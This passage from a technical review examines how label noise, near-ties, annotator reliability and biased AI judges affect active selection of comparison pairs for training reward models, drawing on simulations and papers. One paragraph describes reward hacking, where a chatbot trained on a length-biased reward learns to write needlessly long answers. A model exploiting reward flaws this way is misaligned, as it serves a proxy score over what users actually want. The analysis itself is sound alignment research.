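The effect is largest for clear pairs. No pair can have a fitted margin above 2.20, because the better response never wins more than 90% of the votes. When the vote share is close to 0% or 100%, a small change in votes also implies a large change in margin. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which a Bradley–Terry model infers the preference between options A and B from how each compares with option C. If A beats C with probability 0.9999 and C beats B with probability 0.02, the model predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time. Lowering 0.9999 to 0.9801 reduces that prediction to 50.1%.

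This pattern holds only if labels flip at the same rate for every pair. If annotators instead guess on ties, the relative distortion is largest on near-ties. True margins of 0.5, 2 and 4 then have fitted margins of about 0.19, 1.58 and 3.59, or 39%, 79% and 90% of the true values.

With few labels, a plain Bradley–Terry fit that ignores label flips can be more accurate than one that corrects for them. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped and this rate is known. The correction removes the bias but increases the variance, because it amplifies random fluctuations along with the signal. By the usual large-sample formulas, the plain fit has the smaller average squared error up to about 250 labels on a pair with a margin of 0.5, but only up to about 47 on a pair with a margin of 2. A reward model pools thousands of labels through shared features, so it normally has far more than either number.

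*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) shows both sides of this tradeoff in simulations that measure the error in θ as a fraction of its length. When 10% to 40% of labels were flipped at random, the error averaged 0.632 for plain logistic regression and 0.385 for a version that includes a flip rate. Plain logistic regression did better on unflipped labels, with an error of 0.162 compared with 0.311.

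#### Errors of scale and errors of direction

Distorting the scale of a fitted reward model is a smaller problem than distorting its direction. If every fitted margin is 79% of the true one, the model still ranks all responses correctly. Luo and colleagues explain that random flips shrink the scale of the fit but don't change its direction, provided that the feature differences in the data are spread evenly in all directions. In their simulations, modelling the flips reduced the angle between the fitted and true parameters only slightly, from 0.383 to 0.374.

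Active selection does not spread feature differences evenly, so label flips can distort the relative weights of features. Suppose the true parameters are θ = (1, 4) and the labels come from two pairs, z = (1, 0) and z = (0, 1), with margins of 1 and 4. With 10% flips, the fitted parameters are about (0.78, 2.05), so the second feature's weight is 2.6 times the first's instead of 4 times. If one response has three more units of the first feature and the other has one more unit of the second, the true margin is 3 − 4 = −1, but the fitted margin is +0.28. The reward model therefore scores the worse response higher, and more labels on the same two pairs won't correct this.

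A near-tie would correct the estimated trade-off. The pair z = (4, −1) has a true margin of zero, so its votes split evenly with or without flips. Its labels therefore show the correct trade-off, that four units of the first feature are worth one unit of the second. The votes also split evenly under a lower scale or guessing, but guessing makes the split nearly even on pairs that are merely close to a tie, so the labels determine the trade-off less precisely. The argument does not hold if the labels are biased towards one response.

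Flips that depend on the features do more harm. When Luo and colleagues tied the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference, the angle rose to 0.591 for the plain model and 0.571 for the model with a constant flip rate, compared with 0.153 with unflipped labels. Flips limited to clear pairs, with margins of at least 3.5, raised the angle from 0.078 to 0.150, and including a constant flip rate in the model lowered it to 0.093.

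Wrong labels on clear pairs are also easier to find afterwards. Luo and colleagues calculate the error rate of the best possible test for whether a single label was flipped, assuming θ is known and flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely. It is 1/(1 + e^|m|), which is 38% at a margin of 0.5 and 1.8% at a margin of 4. A flipped near-tie label looks just like expected noise. These flips make choices look more random than they are, which biases the estimated scale of the rewards, and cleaning the data can't fully undo this bias.

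Assuming the wrong noise distribution can bias some parts of an estimate and not others. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) fitted a Bradley–Terry model to simulated choices whose noise followed other distributions, such as the normal. The bias in one item's estimated merit exceeded 0.16, but the estimated effects of features shared by all items were unbiased.

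Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model on about 20,000 comparisons with direct preference optimisation, which uses the Bradley–Terry likelihood. A separate reward model judged its answers against those of a model trained on unflipped labels. The model trained on flipped labels won 45.9% of the time with 10% of the labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped, where 50% would mean no loss. Correcting the training loss for the known flip rate raised these win rates to 49.4% and 40.0%. Part of the remaining gap is probably lost information, which no correction can restore. At a flip rate of 30%, even a label on a tie keeps only 16% of its value.

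### Why adaptive selection can lock an error in

The choice of pairs affects the precision of the estimate and, when the model is wrong, also the value it converges to. In the homework example, with 10% flips, labels at a margin of 0.5 give a fitted scale of 0.79, and labels at a margin of 4 give 0.51. An equal mix gives 0.52, because the clear pairs mostly determine the fit.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same effect. If the truth is y = x² and the model is a straight line, a line fitted to data from one part of the range fits badly elsewhere. If the model is correct, the same lopsided data do little harm.

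Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that active selection uses the model to choose the data as well as to fit them. An error in the fit can therefore lead to choices of data that preserve the error. This happens on the homework pairs with uniform flips, because the weighted D-optimal rule always picks the pair whose *estimated* margin is closest to 2.4.

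1. Labels on near-ties give a fitted scale of about 0.8, so the rule picks pairs with a true margin of 3.
2. Fitting only those new labels gives a scale of 0.61, so the next pairs have a true margin of 3.9.
3. Those labels give a scale of 0.52, and the rule moves on to a margin of 4.6.

The rule keeps drifting toward clearer pairs because it targets a fitted margin of 2.4, and labels with 10% flips can't produce a fitted margin above 2.2. Keeping the old labels in the fit slows the drift but doesn't stop it. The rule ends up choosing the clearest pairs in the pool, whose labels provide almost no information, even though the best margin was about 1.8. Any flip rate above about 8% has this effect. So with uniform flips, the danger in trusting the Bradley–Terry model is that the rule will select too few near-ties.

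A bias near ties can also keep a different rule, which picks the pairs with the smallest estimated margin, from correcting the reward model. Suppose every extra 100 words lowers the true reward by 0.2, and annotators lean towards longer responses as described above. On pairs that differ by 100 words, 53% choose the longer response, so the reward model learns that 100 extra words raise the reward by 0.13. On pairs that differ by 1,000 words, the true margin is −2 and only 12% choose the longer response, so their labels would reveal the mistake. But the estimated margin of those pairs is 1.3, so the rule keeps picking the 100-word pairs, whose labels reinforce the error.

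The weighted D-optimal rule avoids this problem. The difference in length is ten times as large in the 1,000-word pairs, so the rule scores them 100 times as high before any labels come in. Their labels bring the estimate to about −0.19 for every 100 words.

If no such labels arrive, the error spreads beyond near-ties. The reward model adds 1.3 units to an answer's reward for 1,000 extra words, so a chatbot trained on that reward learns to write longer answers. Liu and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which training pushes a language model towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. A small average error on the labelled pairs can then have a large effect.

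Tang and colleagues divide the prediction error of a misspecified model into three terms. The first is the error of the best model in the assumed family, which no selection rule can change. The second is the gap between that model and the fitted one. The third is an interaction between the two, which is negative when the errors partly cancel. Their upper bound on the total error is proportional to the largest ratio, over all inputs, of how often an input occurs in use to how often it occurs in training. A rule that almost never selects clear pairs makes this ratio very large, because a trained chatbot's reward depends on clear differences as well as close ones.

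In simulations by Sloman and colleagues, including a preference-learning experiment, the lasting error from adaptive selection grew with the degree of misspecification. It shrank when the model assumed more noise in the observations. This suggests including a flip rate in a reward model even when its exact value is unknown, although simulations by Luo and colleagues show that doing so has a drawback when labels are not flipped.

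## Selection rules that include a model of label noise

The selection rules described so far score pairs with the Bradley–Terry curve, but their formulas also work with other choice curves. A designer who thinks some labels are less reliable can choose a curve that reflects this, which changes the pairs' scores. How much the selection changes depends on whether the noise comes from the pair, the annotator or an AI judge's bias.

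### Questions that people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) describes a robot that has to learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate. At first, all speeds between 0 and 10 metres per second are equally plausible. A rule that tries to split the possibilities in half would ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. Nobody can tell those two movements apart, so the answer would not reliably show which half of the range contains the preferred speed.

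Volume removal, a popular rule in robotics, has this flaw. Let p̄ be the probability that the first option wins, averaged over the plausible values of θ. For two options, the rule's score is

1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)²,

which is highest at p̄ = ½. The score ignores why the average is ½. Two identical movements always give p̄ = ½, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that such a question is a global optimum of the rule. They argue that volume removal works in practice because the search usually settles on some other pair first.

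Bıyık and colleagues compare two questions. For the first, every plausible θ predicts a 50% chance of each option. For the second, half of the plausible values of θ predict that the person will almost surely choose the first option, and the other half predict the same for the second option. Both questions have p̄ = ½, so volume removal scores them equally. Information gain scores the second question higher, just as it scores an unexplored pair higher than a known tie, because it subtracts a term that Bıyık and colleagues interpret as the person's own uncertainty when answering.

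In simulations of four tasks, with 100 random reward functions each, information gain learned faster than volume removal and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. In a user study, 15 people took part on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot, each answering 15 questions from each rule in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from their answers to those questions.

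These results show the benefit of accounting for expected noise, but the calculation assumes that the person is as uncertain as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person. Including excess noise would mean replacing the Bradley–Terry curve. For example, if annotators guess on ties, with the flip rate of ½e^(−|m|) used earlier, the information gain for a pair with an estimated margin of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 falls from 0.002 bits to about 0.00005. For an estimated tie with a standard deviation of 2, it falls only from 0.33 bits to 0.25, because the true margin is probably far from zero. That pair still ranks first among the four compared earlier. Excess noise on ties therefore matters much less for a rule that seeks pairs with uncertain margins than for one that seeks known ties.

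If the scale β is unknown, the selection rule must also account for this. Bıyık and colleagues derive two scores for unknown noise parameters. One averages the information gain over the parameters' plausible values, which measures what a label would add if we then learned their true values. The other takes less computation and counts information about the noise parameters along with information about θ. Neither score subtracts the information about θ that is lost because the noise parameters stay unknown.

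### Noise that depends on how far apart the items are

Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, place items such as foods as points in a space, where similar items are close together. Each person has an *ideal point* w in the same space and prefers items near it. The reward of an item is minus its squared distance from w, so the margin between items p and q is

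m = ‖w − q‖² − ‖w − p‖².

The squared length of w cancels in this difference, so the margin is linear in w. The model is therefore the earlier linear one with an extra feature of known weight. The person picks p with probability σ(km), where k is a scale like β but can differ from pair to pair.

Canal and colleagues give three forms for k. If D is the distance between the two items and k₀ a constant, they are:

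- constant: k = k₀
- normalised: k = k₀ / (2D)
- decaying: k = k₀e^(−2D)

The margin equals 2Dt, where D is the distance between the two items and t is the person's distance from the boundary where both items are equally good. Under constant noise, the log-odds are 2k₀Dt, so people answer more reliably as the items move apart. Under normalised noise, the log-odds are k₀t, so the distance between the items doesn't affect reliability. Under decaying noise, people answer unreliably when the items are very close together or very far apart.

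The table shows the chance that a person one unit from the boundary, on the line through both items, picks the better item. It uses k₀ = 1. The last row is for a fourth model, described below, with its noise level set to 0.5.

| Noise model | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% | Over 99% |
| Normalised | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
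| Decaying | 54% | 59% | 57% | 52% | 50% |
| Growing with distance from the ideal point | 57% | 77% | 85% | 88% | 85% |

Canal and colleagues propose two selection rules that approximate information gain. One picks the pair with the highest value of

ks − λ|p̄ − ½|,

where s is the standard deviation of the margin and λ sets the balance between the terms. The other replaces the second term with the distance between the pair's boundary and the current estimate of w, which is faster to compute. Both rules favour estimated ties, whatever the noise form. The noise form changes how far apart the items are. With constant noise the rules favour distant items, and with normalised noise they are indifferent to distance. With decaying noise they favour items half a unit apart, where D·e^(−2D) is highest.

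The researchers fitted all three forms to 958,479 judgements of which of two foods was more like a third. When they assumed normally distributed errors, the constant form fitted best in 3 dimensions and the normalised form in 4, 5, 7, 9 and 12. This is some evidence from people that noise grows with the feature difference, in which case very different responses lose their advantage on ties. But people were judging similarity rather than preference, and the researchers used the same judgements to place the foods in the space.

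Simulated people answered the preference questions. In one test, their answers followed normalised noise with normal errors, while the selection rules assumed decaying noise with logistic errors. All the methods became less accurate, but their ranking stayed the same. A roughly correct noise model may therefore be enough to choose pairs. However, Canal and colleagues had almost a million judgements to estimate k₀, far more than most labelling projects could buy before choosing pairs.

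### Noise that grows with distance from the ideal point

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, assume that people judge items less precisely the further the items are from their ideal point. Let A be the squared distance from w to q, and B the squared distance from w to p. A person perceives each with a random error whose standard deviation is σ₀ times the squared distance itself. The error in the difference then has standard deviation σ₀√(A² + B²), and the person picks p with probability

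σ((A − B) / (σ₀√(A² + B²))).

This probability depends only on the ratio of A to B. With σ₀ = 0.5, a person picks the better item 71% of the time whether the squared distances are 1 and 2 or 100 and 200. Squared distances of 10 and 11 have the same margin as 1 and 2, but the person picks the better item only 53% of the time. At a fixed margin, the model therefore makes labels noisier when both items are poor, so near-ties are not all equally noisy.

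Nadagouda and colleagues motivate the model by saying that people answer unreliably when items are almost identical or entirely different. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for unreliable answers about almost identical items. The new model also accounts for unreliable answers about very different items.

#### Deriving the best pair

The researchers' method, called Info-Synth, computes the best pair directly instead of searching a pool. It assumes that the current belief about w follows a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and it maximises information gain in steps:

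1. The label is least predictable when each item has a 50% chance of winning. This happens if μ lies exactly halfway between the items. For every possible ideal point on one side of μ there is an equally likely one on the opposite side, and a person there would give the opposite answer with the same probability.
2. The items are then at μ + rv and μ − rv, for some direction v and distance r. The information gain is larger if the person's answer would be predictable once w was known, so the method looks for large log-odds on average.
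3. The best direction v is the one in which Σ has the largest variance, because the ideal point is likely to be furthest from the boundary there.
4. Increasing r increases the margin, but it also moves both items away from the ideal point, which adds noise. By an approximation that averages the numerator and the denominator separately, the log-odds are largest when T/r + r is smallest, where T is the sum of the variances in all directions. This gives r = √T. In practice, the best r also depends on σ₀, so the program starts at √T and searches numerically.

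For example, suppose there are two dimensions with variances of 4 and 1. Then T = 5 and r is about 2.24, so the items are about 4.5 units apart along the first axis. Once labels have reduced both variances to a tenth of these values, the items are about 1.4 units apart. With constant noise, the log-odds would keep growing with r, and the best pair would be as far apart as the space allowed.

Every pair that Info-Synth creates has an estimated margin of zero. The noise model changes how far apart the items are but not this margin. Few of these pairs are true near-ties. If the ideal point in the example is one standard deviation from μ along the first axis, it is 0.24 units from one item and 4.24 from the other, and with σ₀ = 0.5 the person picks the closer item 88% of the time.

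If annotators can only compare existing items, the computed pair may not be available. Replacing each computed item with its nearest existing neighbour can change the pair's direction and separation. For text, Nadagouda and colleagues therefore score existing pairs on how close their midpoint is to μ and how close their difference is to the ideal difference, then compute the information gain only for the best-scoring pairs. They weight the difference a tenth as much as the midpoint, because a strict requirement on the difference could leave too few candidates.

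#### What the experiments test

The first experiments used artificial items and ideal points, with five trials of 100 questions each. Info-Synth estimated the ideal point more accurately than random questions. It did about as well as an earlier method for creating questions when σ₀ was 0.001, and better when σ₀ was 0.1. The researchers note that the earlier method was not designed for their noise model, so the comparison favours Info-Synth.

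The second set used real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The main result comes from one randomly picked person with 1,874 recorded choices, and the researchers repeated it for people with 1,010 and 837. A language model turned each summary into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduced to 128. Their method predicted the person's choices about as well as a search that computed the information gain of every candidate pair, and took much less time per question. They used σ₀ values of 0.1 and 0.3. Although the labels are human, the experiment compares ways of searching for pairs and does not test whether the noise model predicts people's choices better than a constant scale would.

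The third tuned three settings, called gains, that control how sharply a simulated wheeled robot corrects its course. A program standing in for the engineer measured how far the robot strayed from its path under each group of settings. It chose between two groups with a probability given by a sigmoid curve, so its choice was close to a coin flip when the results were similar. Info-Synth gave the lowest tracking error in all of these tests, although a search of a finite pool sometimes came close. But the labels depended on the difference in tracking error, as in the Bradley–Terry model, not on the noise model Info-Synth assumes. Its advantage here probably came from being free to create any pair.

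Choosing σ₀ remains a practical problem, because estimating it would take labels at several distances from an ideal point that is itself unknown. The model also assumes that an ideal point exists. This suits the length of an answer, which can be too short or too long, but not correctness, where more is always better.

### Choosing the annotator along with the pair

Some annotators are more careful than others, and one person may be reliable about cooking but not about tax law. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lets the scale vary with both the annotator and the context, and uses D-optimal design to choose the conversation and the annotator together. The paper proves that its reward estimate is asymptotically D-optimal, meaning that the estimate's precision, as measured by the determinant, approaches the best possible as the number of labels grows.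 In the paper's experiments, the method beat random selection and methods that choose only the conversation or only the annotator.

The earlier formula for the value of a label at a lower scale shows who should label what. For a pair with feature differences of a given length, it gives:

| Annotator | Value at m = 0 | Value at m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, β = 1 | 0.250 | 0.018 |
| Less careful, β = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.026 |

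On a tie, the careful annotator's label is four times as informative as the less careful annotator's. At a margin of 4, the less careful annotator's label is more informative, because the careful one's answer is almost certain in advance. If the two pairs isolate different features and each annotator labels one, giving the tie to the careful annotator makes the determinant about six times as large as the opposite assignment does. A constant-noise design would pick the same two pairs but have no reason to prefer either assignment. Low average reliability on near-ties is therefore a reason to send them to careful annotators, if any are available, rather than avoid them.

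Preferring a less careful annotator on clear pairs works only if β is known, because the size of the margin is inferred from how often that annotator makes mistakes.

Near-ties are also poor pairs for estimating β. If the margin is known and β is close to 1, a label's information about β follows the m² w(m) curve from the homework example. Estimating β to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about 230 labels at the curve's peak, a margin of about 2.4, and about 1,700 at a margin of 0.5. If the method sends near-ties to the annotators it estimates to be careful, their labels can do little to correct a wrong estimate. Every annotator would also have to label some clear pairs, and enough of them in every topic when β differs by topic.

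The experiments include PRISM, a public dataset that records who gave each label, so the researchers could estimate annotators' scales from real choices. But estimating scales is much easier with many labels from each person than in a new project where each annotator has labelled a few dozen pairs.

### AI judges with a bias to estimate

When an AI system does some of the labelling, the main concern is systematic bias. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, combine a few trusted human labels with many labels from a language model. Human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with log-odds z·θ. The judge's log-odds are

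z·θ + u·a,

where u lists the differences between the two responses that might bias the judge, such as length, and a is the unknown strength of each bias.

One could instead measure the judge's errors on human-labelled data and correct for them before selection starts. Du and colleagues show that active selection can undo this correction. Suppose the judge overrates long answers to coding questions and underrates long essays by the same amount. These errors cancel on a balanced dataset, but if the selection rule picks mostly coding questions, the reward model learns to favour length.

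Estimating the bias and the reward together avoids this problem but costs information. In the simplest case, θ and a are single numbers. Each judge label has a weight t, equal to the judge's probability of choosing the first response times that of choosing the second. Summed over all the labels, the information about θ that remains is

Σtz² − (Σtzu)² / Σtu².

The subtracted term measures how much is lost by not knowing the bias. It is largest when z and u always rise and fall together, because it is then impossible to tell from the labels whether the judge rewards accuracy or length.

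Suppose θ measures how much people value accuracy and a measures how much the judge favors length. Before any labels are collected, both estimates are zero and every weight is 0.25. The table compares three batches of 100 judge labels, all with z = 2.

| Pairs in the batch | Information about θ if the bias is known | Lost by estimating the bias | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more accurate answer is always longer (u = 2) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
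| It is longer in 75 pairs and shorter in 25 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| It is longer in 50 pairs and shorter in 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A design that ignores the need to estimate the bias rates the three batches equally. In the first batch, ten human labels with z = 2 would add more information about θ than the hundred judge labels do.

The bias also changes which near-ties are worth labelling. The weight t is highest when the judge is undecided. If the judge favours the longer response by one unit of reward, it is undecided when people prefer the shorter one by one unit. A near-tie for people can therefore be a fairly clear case for the judge, whose label then carries less weight.

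Du and colleagues call their rule nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD). It also gives more weight to errors in θ that would have a larger effect on the behaviour of the chatbot trained with the reward model.

#### The price of learning the bias features

The rule needs to know which features bias the judge, and Du and colleagues learn these from earlier comparisons that have both human and judge labels. With n new judge labels and m₀ earlier comparisons, they show that the expected loss is approximately

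Φ/n + C/m₀,

where Φ and C depend on the design. In one of their simulations, Φ is 50/49 and C is 25/98. If there are only a quarter as many earlier comparisons as new labels, the second term equals the first, so learning the features doubles the loss.

Having to estimate the bias can make the simpler design better. In a simulation with 960 new judge labels, a design that did not account for this did better than NAOD when there were few earlier comparisons. The two performed about equally when there were as many earlier comparisons as new labels, and NAOD did better when there were twice as many.

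Du and colleagues also used 17 AI judges to test the rule on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers. They varied the number of human labels from 32 to 512 and the number of judge labels from 256 to 1,024. "Regret" in the table measures how much worse a chatbot policy based on the learned reward would be than one based on a reference fitted to human labels, so lower is better.

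| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on new human choices |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Same as NAOD, ignoring the cost of estimating the bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Du and colleagues report that NAOD had 29% less regret than the version that ignores the cost of estimating the bias, and lower regret in 14 of 15 random data splits. The gain was usually larger for judges whose bias was harder to separate from human preference, as the theory predicts, and shrank as the number of judge labels grew. The entropy rule, which in its usual form picks the pairs with the least predictable labels, left the model worse than at the start.

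On new human choices, NAOD was only 0.05 percentage points more accurate than random selection. Its advantage is therefore mostly in regret, which depends on a reference model rather than new human judgements. The method also used 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels to learn the bias features, and the researchers did not count these towards the budget. That is at least 16 times the number of new human labels in any test.

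## Experiments on seeking and avoiding near-ties

Researchers have tested rules that seek near-ties and rules that avoid them, and both kinds have beaten random selection. In most of these tests, a program or an existing model supplied the labels instead of human annotators, so the labels contain only the errors built into that source. Researchers can use such a test to see how a rule performs under one kind of noise, but they need human labels to find out whether people's own errors make near-ties a poor use of the labeling budget.

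### Recorded human choices

Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule, which picks the pair with the highest D − |m̂|, on human labels from Anthropic's public dataset of choices between chatbot answers. The dataset has one recorded choice per pair, so they looked up that choice instead of asking an annotator. They used a frozen language model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, to turn the answers into features, and trained only a linear reward on those features. The program selected 50 pairs at a time and refitted the reward after each batch. The researchers averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test pairs.

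The greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four other rules. The D-optimal rule did well at first and then improved little. The smallest-margin rule started slowly but ended close to the greedy rule. Zhao and Jun attribute the greedy rule's lead to its two terms. D resembles the D-optimal rule's criterion, and |m̂| is the smallest-margin rule's score. They say the D-optimal rule plateaued because it doesn't use the labels, but the formula they give for it weights each pair by its estimated margin, which depends on the labels.

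A rule that favours near-ties beat random selection even though these labels include whatever excess noise and bias the annotators had. This counts against the third premise, but no rule in the test deliberately sought wide margins, so the test can't show whether one would have done better still. The evidence is also limited because the greedy rule favours *uncertain* estimated ties, many of which have a clear winner.

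Accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on near-ties, because the test labels are single human choices too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, ranking a pair with margin m correctly instead of wrongly raises the expected accuracy on it by 2σ(m) − 1, which is 76 percentage points at a margin of 2, 24 at 0.5 and 5 at 0.1. The greedy rule's lead therefore probably comes mostly from pairs with clearer winners, because the labels it selects also help estimate the value of those pairs' features.

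The setup treats human choices as error-free. Zhao and Jun compute z by subtracting the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's, and conclude that every true margin is positive. But under their own model, annotators pick the worse answer 27% of the time at a margin of 1. The subtraction order doesn't affect the greedy rule, which uses only the size of m̂. Selective sampling, one of the competing rules, takes the first pair it finds whose lower confidence bound is below a threshold such as 0.1. With z computed this way, the sign of m̂ shows whether the model's prediction matches the hidden label, so selective sampling used information that a real project would not have.

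#### Picking the best of eight answers

In a second test, another language model wrote eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Each reward model trained on these human labels picked the answer it scored highest, and two large public reward models scored the picks. Zhao and Jun report the greedy rule's relative improvement, which is its lead over a competing rule divided by that rule's lead over a random pick. If a random answer scores 1.0, the competitor's pick 2.0 and the greedy rule's pick 2.1, the relative improvement is 10%.

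The greedy rule beat all five competitors at all three labeling budgets. Its margin was largest over selective sampling and smaller over the D-optimal rule, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Reward models did the scoring instead of people, so the result shows only that the rule's picks agree better with other reward models.

#### Near-ties that all look alike

The third test used simulated labels and Zhao and Jun's other method, which works in rounds. The pool had 100 pairs in 15 dimensions. The 60 "easy" pairs had margins between 0.61 and 1.00, and their feature differences each pointed in a random direction. The 40 "hard" pairs had margins between 0.045 and 0.09, and their feature differences were only 0.15 units long and pointed in nearly the same direction.

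The smallest-margin rule did far worse than every other rule. It concentrated on the hard pairs, in which the two responses are similar as well as nearly tied. A label on one of these pairs gives about 0.0056 units of information, while a label on an easy pair with a margin of 0.8 gives 0.214, or 38 times as much. The hard pairs also span only two of the 15 dimensions, so labels on them left most of θ unknown. Excess noise did not contribute to this failure, because the simulated annotators made no errors beyond those the model assumes.

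Zhao and Jun's method did best at both budgets they report, 10,048 and 20,000 labels, as measured by the share of pairs whose estimated margin exceeded its estimated uncertainty. This share measures confidence rather than correctness. The practical version of their method fits the reward to all the labels it has collected, without the fresh labels their theory requires.

### Scripted teachers for simulated robots

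Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for robots that learn from comparisons. A program plays the teacher. It knows the true return of each clip and answers with one chosen defect at a time:

| Teacher | How it answers | Effect on near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher return | No errors |
| Stoc | Picks at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, β = 1 | Expected noise only |
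| Mistake | Picks the higher return, then flips 10% of its answers | Same error rate as on clear pairs |
| Skip | Discards a pair if both clips earn too little | No errors |
| Equal | Reports a tie if the two returns are close | No errors, many tie reports |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | Consistent errors where the start and the end favour different clips |

The Myopic teacher weights each step 0.9 times as heavily as the step after it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight. If two clips have nearly equal returns, a small advantage at the end can decide the answer every time, just as a bias towards length can when the responses are text. None of the teachers is more random on near-ties than the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so the benchmark can't be used to test the second premise.

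Lee and colleagues first trained robots on four tasks with two learning algorithms, always picking pairs by model disagreement. They measured each robot's return as a share of its return when trained on the true reward. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did badly with Stoc and Mistake. Softening the labels from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05 helped little with the Mistake teacher.

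#### More ties and better robots

The researchers then compared selection rules on one task, teaching a four-legged robot to walk. Each rule started from a random batch of pairs. The disagreement rule picked the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most, and the entropy rule picked those with the most unpredictable labels. Another rule spread its picks widely over the batch, and two hybrids combined the approaches. The disagreement and entropy rules trained the robot better than random selection did, but spreading the picks did not help.

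Lee and colleagues also counted tie reports with the Equal teacher and 2,000 questions. The uncertainty-based rules received more ties than the other rules, but their robots still earned higher returns. The researchers take this as a sign that uncertain pairs are very informative even when the answer is a tie. Because the experiment measured the robot's final return, the result also shows that seeking near-ties can help to train a policy.

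The benefit may depend on how the teacher reports ties. This teacher reports a tie only when the two returns differ by less than 10% of what the current robot earns on average over a clip of that length, so a single tie report always means the returns are close. An annotator who has to choose can show this only through many votes. With Bradley–Terry labels, it takes about 100 forced choices on a tied pair to estimate its margin with a standard error of 0.2. Mu and colleagues gave their scripted teacher the same kind of close pairs but had it answer by coin flip, which removes the information entirely.

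### Noise in the answer and noise in the values

The robot teachers all had fixed values. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, studied what happens when a person's values are unsteady, as they may be when deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. They simulated people who score each option by a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features, asked each one up to 50 questions, and averaged the results over 50 simulated people per setting.

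They compared random questions with two active rules. One picks the pair nearest the current boundary between the two answers, which is a form of the smallest-margin rule. The other is BALD, which picks the pair with the highest expected information gain. Both faced two kinds of noise, each with a strength σ:

- *Response noise* adds a random error with standard deviation σ to the difference in utility. The person picks the first option with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the normal counterpart of the logistic curve.
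- *Preference noise* draws new feature weights for every question, centred on the person's usual ones. With d features, the person picks the first option with probability Φ(m√d / (σ‖z‖)), where ‖z‖ is the length of the feature difference.

With response noise, BALD beat random selection even at high σ, and at σ = 2 it was ahead after as few as 20 questions. The boundary rule beat random selection at small σ and roughly matched it at large σ. Response noise is expected noise with a constant scale, so the annotator here nearly matched the one BALD's formula assumes, and labels on near-ties were no less reliable than the model predicts.

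With preference noise, both rules did about as well as random selection at almost every noise level. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the source of the noise matters. This makes sense because the randomness in preference noise grows with ‖z‖. This is the "normalised" noise of Canal and colleagues, under which very different options lose their advantage.

But the amount of noise also differs. The features ran from 1 to 10, and if they are drawn evenly from that range, the same σ produces about four times as much random error in the utility difference under preference noise as under response noise. With five features and σ = 2, I estimate that response noise reverses about 12% of answers to random questions and preference noise about 32%.

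The two sets of results therefore differ in both the amount and the source of noise, and separating the two effects would require a test at matched error rates.

Keswani and colleagues also changed the simulated person's weights partway through the questions. They cite a kidney-allocation study in which many participants weighted the patients' features differently from one day to the next. With five features, BALD usually overtook random selection again within 10 to 20 questions of the change. With ten features and a change after question 20 or 30, both active rules often did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse. Active rules use earlier answers to choose each question, so outdated answers distort the choice of questions as well as the fit. Active selection's advantage also shrank when the simulated person used features or decision rules that the fitted model lacked.

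### Three rules with the same simulated labels

How well a selection rule works may also depend on how the reward model's uncertainty is estimated. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tests three selection rules with each of five ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty. Its main experiments cover 12 simulated control tasks. Each task had 150,000 pairs of clips, with labels generated from the Bradley–Terry model at a scale that made about 5–15% of them wrong. Each method started with 8 labeled pairs and selected 60 more for labeling. The score was the fitted model's log-likelihood on 3,000 test labels.

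Information gain was the only rule with which all five methods did about as well as with random pairs, or better. The table gives the difference in score, averaged over the 60 labels.

| How the method estimates uncertainty | Information gain minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trains five separate networks | 0.12 | Below 0.001 |
| Fits a bell curve around one trained network (Laplace approximation) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
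| Samples many versions of the last layer | 0.03 | Below 0.001 |
| Tracks a bell curve over 200 combinations of parameters (the paper's own method) | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Switches off random parts of one network (dropout) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

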